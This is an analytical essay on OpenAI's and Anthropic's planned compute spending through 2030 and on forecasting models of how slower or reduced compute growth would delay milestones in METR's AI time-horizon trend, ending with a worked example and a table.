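OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. It later raised the figure to about $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. The figure in a July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but it includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

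Even $856 billion is too little to keep up the recent growth. If spending tripled every year, the five years from 2026 to 2030 would cost 121 times as much as the first (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). To stay within $856 billion, OpenAI could spend only $7 billion in 2026, less than the $9 billion it was projected to spend on research compute alone in 2025. If it starts from $25 billion, it can roughly double its spending each year under the plan.

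Research spending may level off sooner. According to a press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, OpenAI expected to spend just over $25 billion on research compute in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less in 2030. These figures are probably out of date, because the accompanying revenue forecast for 2030 is $275 billion, compared with $350 billion in the July presentation.

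OpenAI also needs outside money. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than it plans to spend on compute. Its other spending, $262 billion, brings the shortfall to $278 billion. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028.

Partners pay for much of the construction and have to raise money too. In early November Oracle sold $10 billion of shares and borrowed another $10 billion at interest rates of 7 to 8.5 percent, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. Oracle says the money fully funds its current round of investment.

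OpenAI's disclosed contracts imply less spending than its plans do. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates that spending under these contracts will total $614 billion by 2030 and peak at $184 billion in 2031, assuming that every project goes ahead on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

Anthropic has committed to rapid near-term growth in its spending on compute. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026, about four times its recent rate of spending. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of these obligations by the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year, the rest comes to about $117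 billion a year, so Anthropic would need to sign more contracts to sustain fourfold growth after 2027.

Anthropic would find it hard to spend much less. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had to pay about 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion in computing commitments whether or not it used the capacity. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees, less than the obligations due within a year, so the company also depends on revenue growth. Its revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the kind of response to better AI that the weak claim predicts.

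*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

Local opposition could slow data centre construction even if the money is available. Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, reports that such opposition disrupted at least 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. After the November elections, half of the proposed additions could face stricter scrutiny, and OpenAI's head of global affairs said that some of the company's projects might be delayed.

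### From compute growth to the time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker calculate what such a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon H depends on effective compute, C × S, where C is training compute and S is software efficiency. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1 percent. Then

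growth rate of H = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of S)

Experiment compute is the only research effort in their model, so in the steady state software efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r is the returns to research effort. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

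growth rate of H = ε × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε × (1 + r) must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

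To check whether ε is constant, the three researchers compared models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Models within each family share training methods but differ in compute. The horizons for Llama come from METR's tasks but were measured less carefully than usual, so these results are weaker. The researchers inferred the horizons for Qwen from benchmark scores.

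If ε is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should have the same slope everywhere. The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. This shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. It was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

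The line flattened slightly at the top. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had less data for its size than an efficient training run would use. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. That raised the R² to 0.949.

This is good evidence that horizons rise steadily with training compute, at least within two model families. But every model in a family uses the same software, so the test cannot show whether software would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments. The predicted delay also depends on the assumption that it would.

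### Seven years late

For their forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They extended these estimates using OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

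If compute growth slows in this way, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at a 50 percent success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50 percent is delayed by only about two years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

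The delays could also be longer. Even after the correction, the Llama and Qwen data curved slightly, which suggests that extra compute may lengthen the horizon less as models grow. A formula that allows for this fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts a seven-year delay to the one-week horizon instead of two. A few models at the top of the range determine the curve, so this result is fragile, but it shows how much the predicted delay depends on ε staying constant.

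### Do the assumptions hold?

When the researchers also included staff growth of 1.6-fold a year in the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's staff growth higher, at 2.3-fold a year. With that rate and their other estimates for OpenAI, the formula gives a cut of 44 percent. Human researchers could therefore do little to make up for slower growth in compute.

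The model assumes that AI systems will not take over research and speed up software progress without more chips. If they did, and the effective amount of research labour grew tenfold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 37 percent under the same formula. The cut may be larger if the AI systems run short of compute for their research.

In Kwa's model for METR, AI research is almost fully automated by late 2032. The delayed forecast doesn't reach a one-month horizon until 2033. In most of Kwa's simulations, AI research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. However, Kwa assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, and slower growth would delay automation too.

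The spending projections behind the seven-year delay were published in the third quarter of 2025 and have already changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected that quarter to burn $107 billion in cash from 2026 to 2029, but by early 2026 it expected to burn $218 billion over the same years. If the company spends the extra money on compute, some milestones should arrive earlier than Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predicted.

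In the model, the rate of progress depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is, so a larger budget does not prevent a slowdown. In the press report on research compute, spending grows 2.2-fold a year until 2028, or 1.14 doublings a year. Better price-performance adds about 0.44 doublings a year, for a total of 1.58. When spending levels off, only the growth from price-performance remains, which is 28 percent of the earlier rate. A time horizon that had been doubling every four months would eventually double every 14 months. Spending more before 2028 makes the later slowdown sharper unless spending keeps rising afterwards.

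### What if compute fell instead?

Growth might also stop altogether, or developers might lose compute they already have. A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of a tenfold cut in compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the original model, which forecasts when the automated coder will arrive and when AI will far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the modified version, a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute and then stays at that level takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as a developer whose compute stays constant. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

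The modification was necessary because the original model multiplies all the training compute a developer has ever used by its current software efficiency. The cut reduces only the compute used each year. Suppose a developer has accumulated 10 units of effective compute and adds 10 a year, which falls to 1 a year after the cut. It keeps the 10 units it has accumulated, because it still has its best model. If software becomes three times as efficient over the next year, only the new unit benefits, because the developer trained its existing models with the old methods. The total after that year is about 12 units, whereas multiplying all the accumulated compute by three would give 30.

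Let Z be the accumulated effective compute and F the training compute used per year. In the modified model,

growth rate of Z = F × S ÷ Z

A tenfold cut in F therefore slows progress tenfold at first. As software improves, each new unit of training compute adds more to Z, and progress partly recovers. In the long run Z grows as fast as software efficiency does.

The cut also slows software research, because it leaves less compute for experiments. Let q be the factor by which research slows at a given level of software efficiency. To reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the developer also needs better software than it would otherwise have had, and the exponent δ from the idea-production equation determines how much harder that is to find. Combining the two effects gives

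slowdown = (q × 10^δ)^(1/(1 + δ))

The AI Futures Model, whose developers surveyed AI researchers, assumes that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. If q is 2.5, the slowdown is fivefold when δ is 1 and 6.3-fold when δ is 2. It would be 2.5-fold if research never got harder, and would approach tenfold if δ were very large.

The modified model represents AI development as one endless training run. In practice, developers sometimes have to start from scratch to use a new design, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger. The largest uncertainty is the current rate of software progress.

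The sixfold slowdown is consistent with the smaller delays that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found. They slow the growth of compute, while the analysis behind the sixfold figure removes most of the compute and never lets it grow back. If compute in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model fell tenfold but then resumed growing 3.7-fold a year, it would regain its old level in about 1.8 years, and milestones far enough in the future would be delayed by about that long. How long a disruption lasts can therefore affect the delay more than how much compute is lost at first.

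The delay also depends on when growth stops. With one set of parameters, the AI Futures Model forecasts that the automated coder will arrive in 2030. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, while stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because by then developers would already have most of the compute they need for the automated coder.

### A worked example

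The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, close to recent estimates of METR's trend. Reaching 167 hours, or one month of work, takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

or about 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute halves and horizon growth falls in proportion, each doubling takes eight months and the milestone is 27 months away. The table adds a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, and a case in which the slowdown begins a year later.

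| Horizon to reach | No slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

If the slowdown starts in a year, it delays the forecast for month-long tasks by only six or seven weeks, because the horizon has already reached 128 hours by then. It delays the forecast for year-long tasks by 16 months.

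Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found a four-year delay for month-long tasks partly because they started from a seven-month doubling time, which left much of the progress until after 2028. At the recent pace, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028, before OpenAI's research spending is projected to level off. A slowdown in 2028 would then mainly delay progress on longer tasks and on tasks that need a higher success rate.
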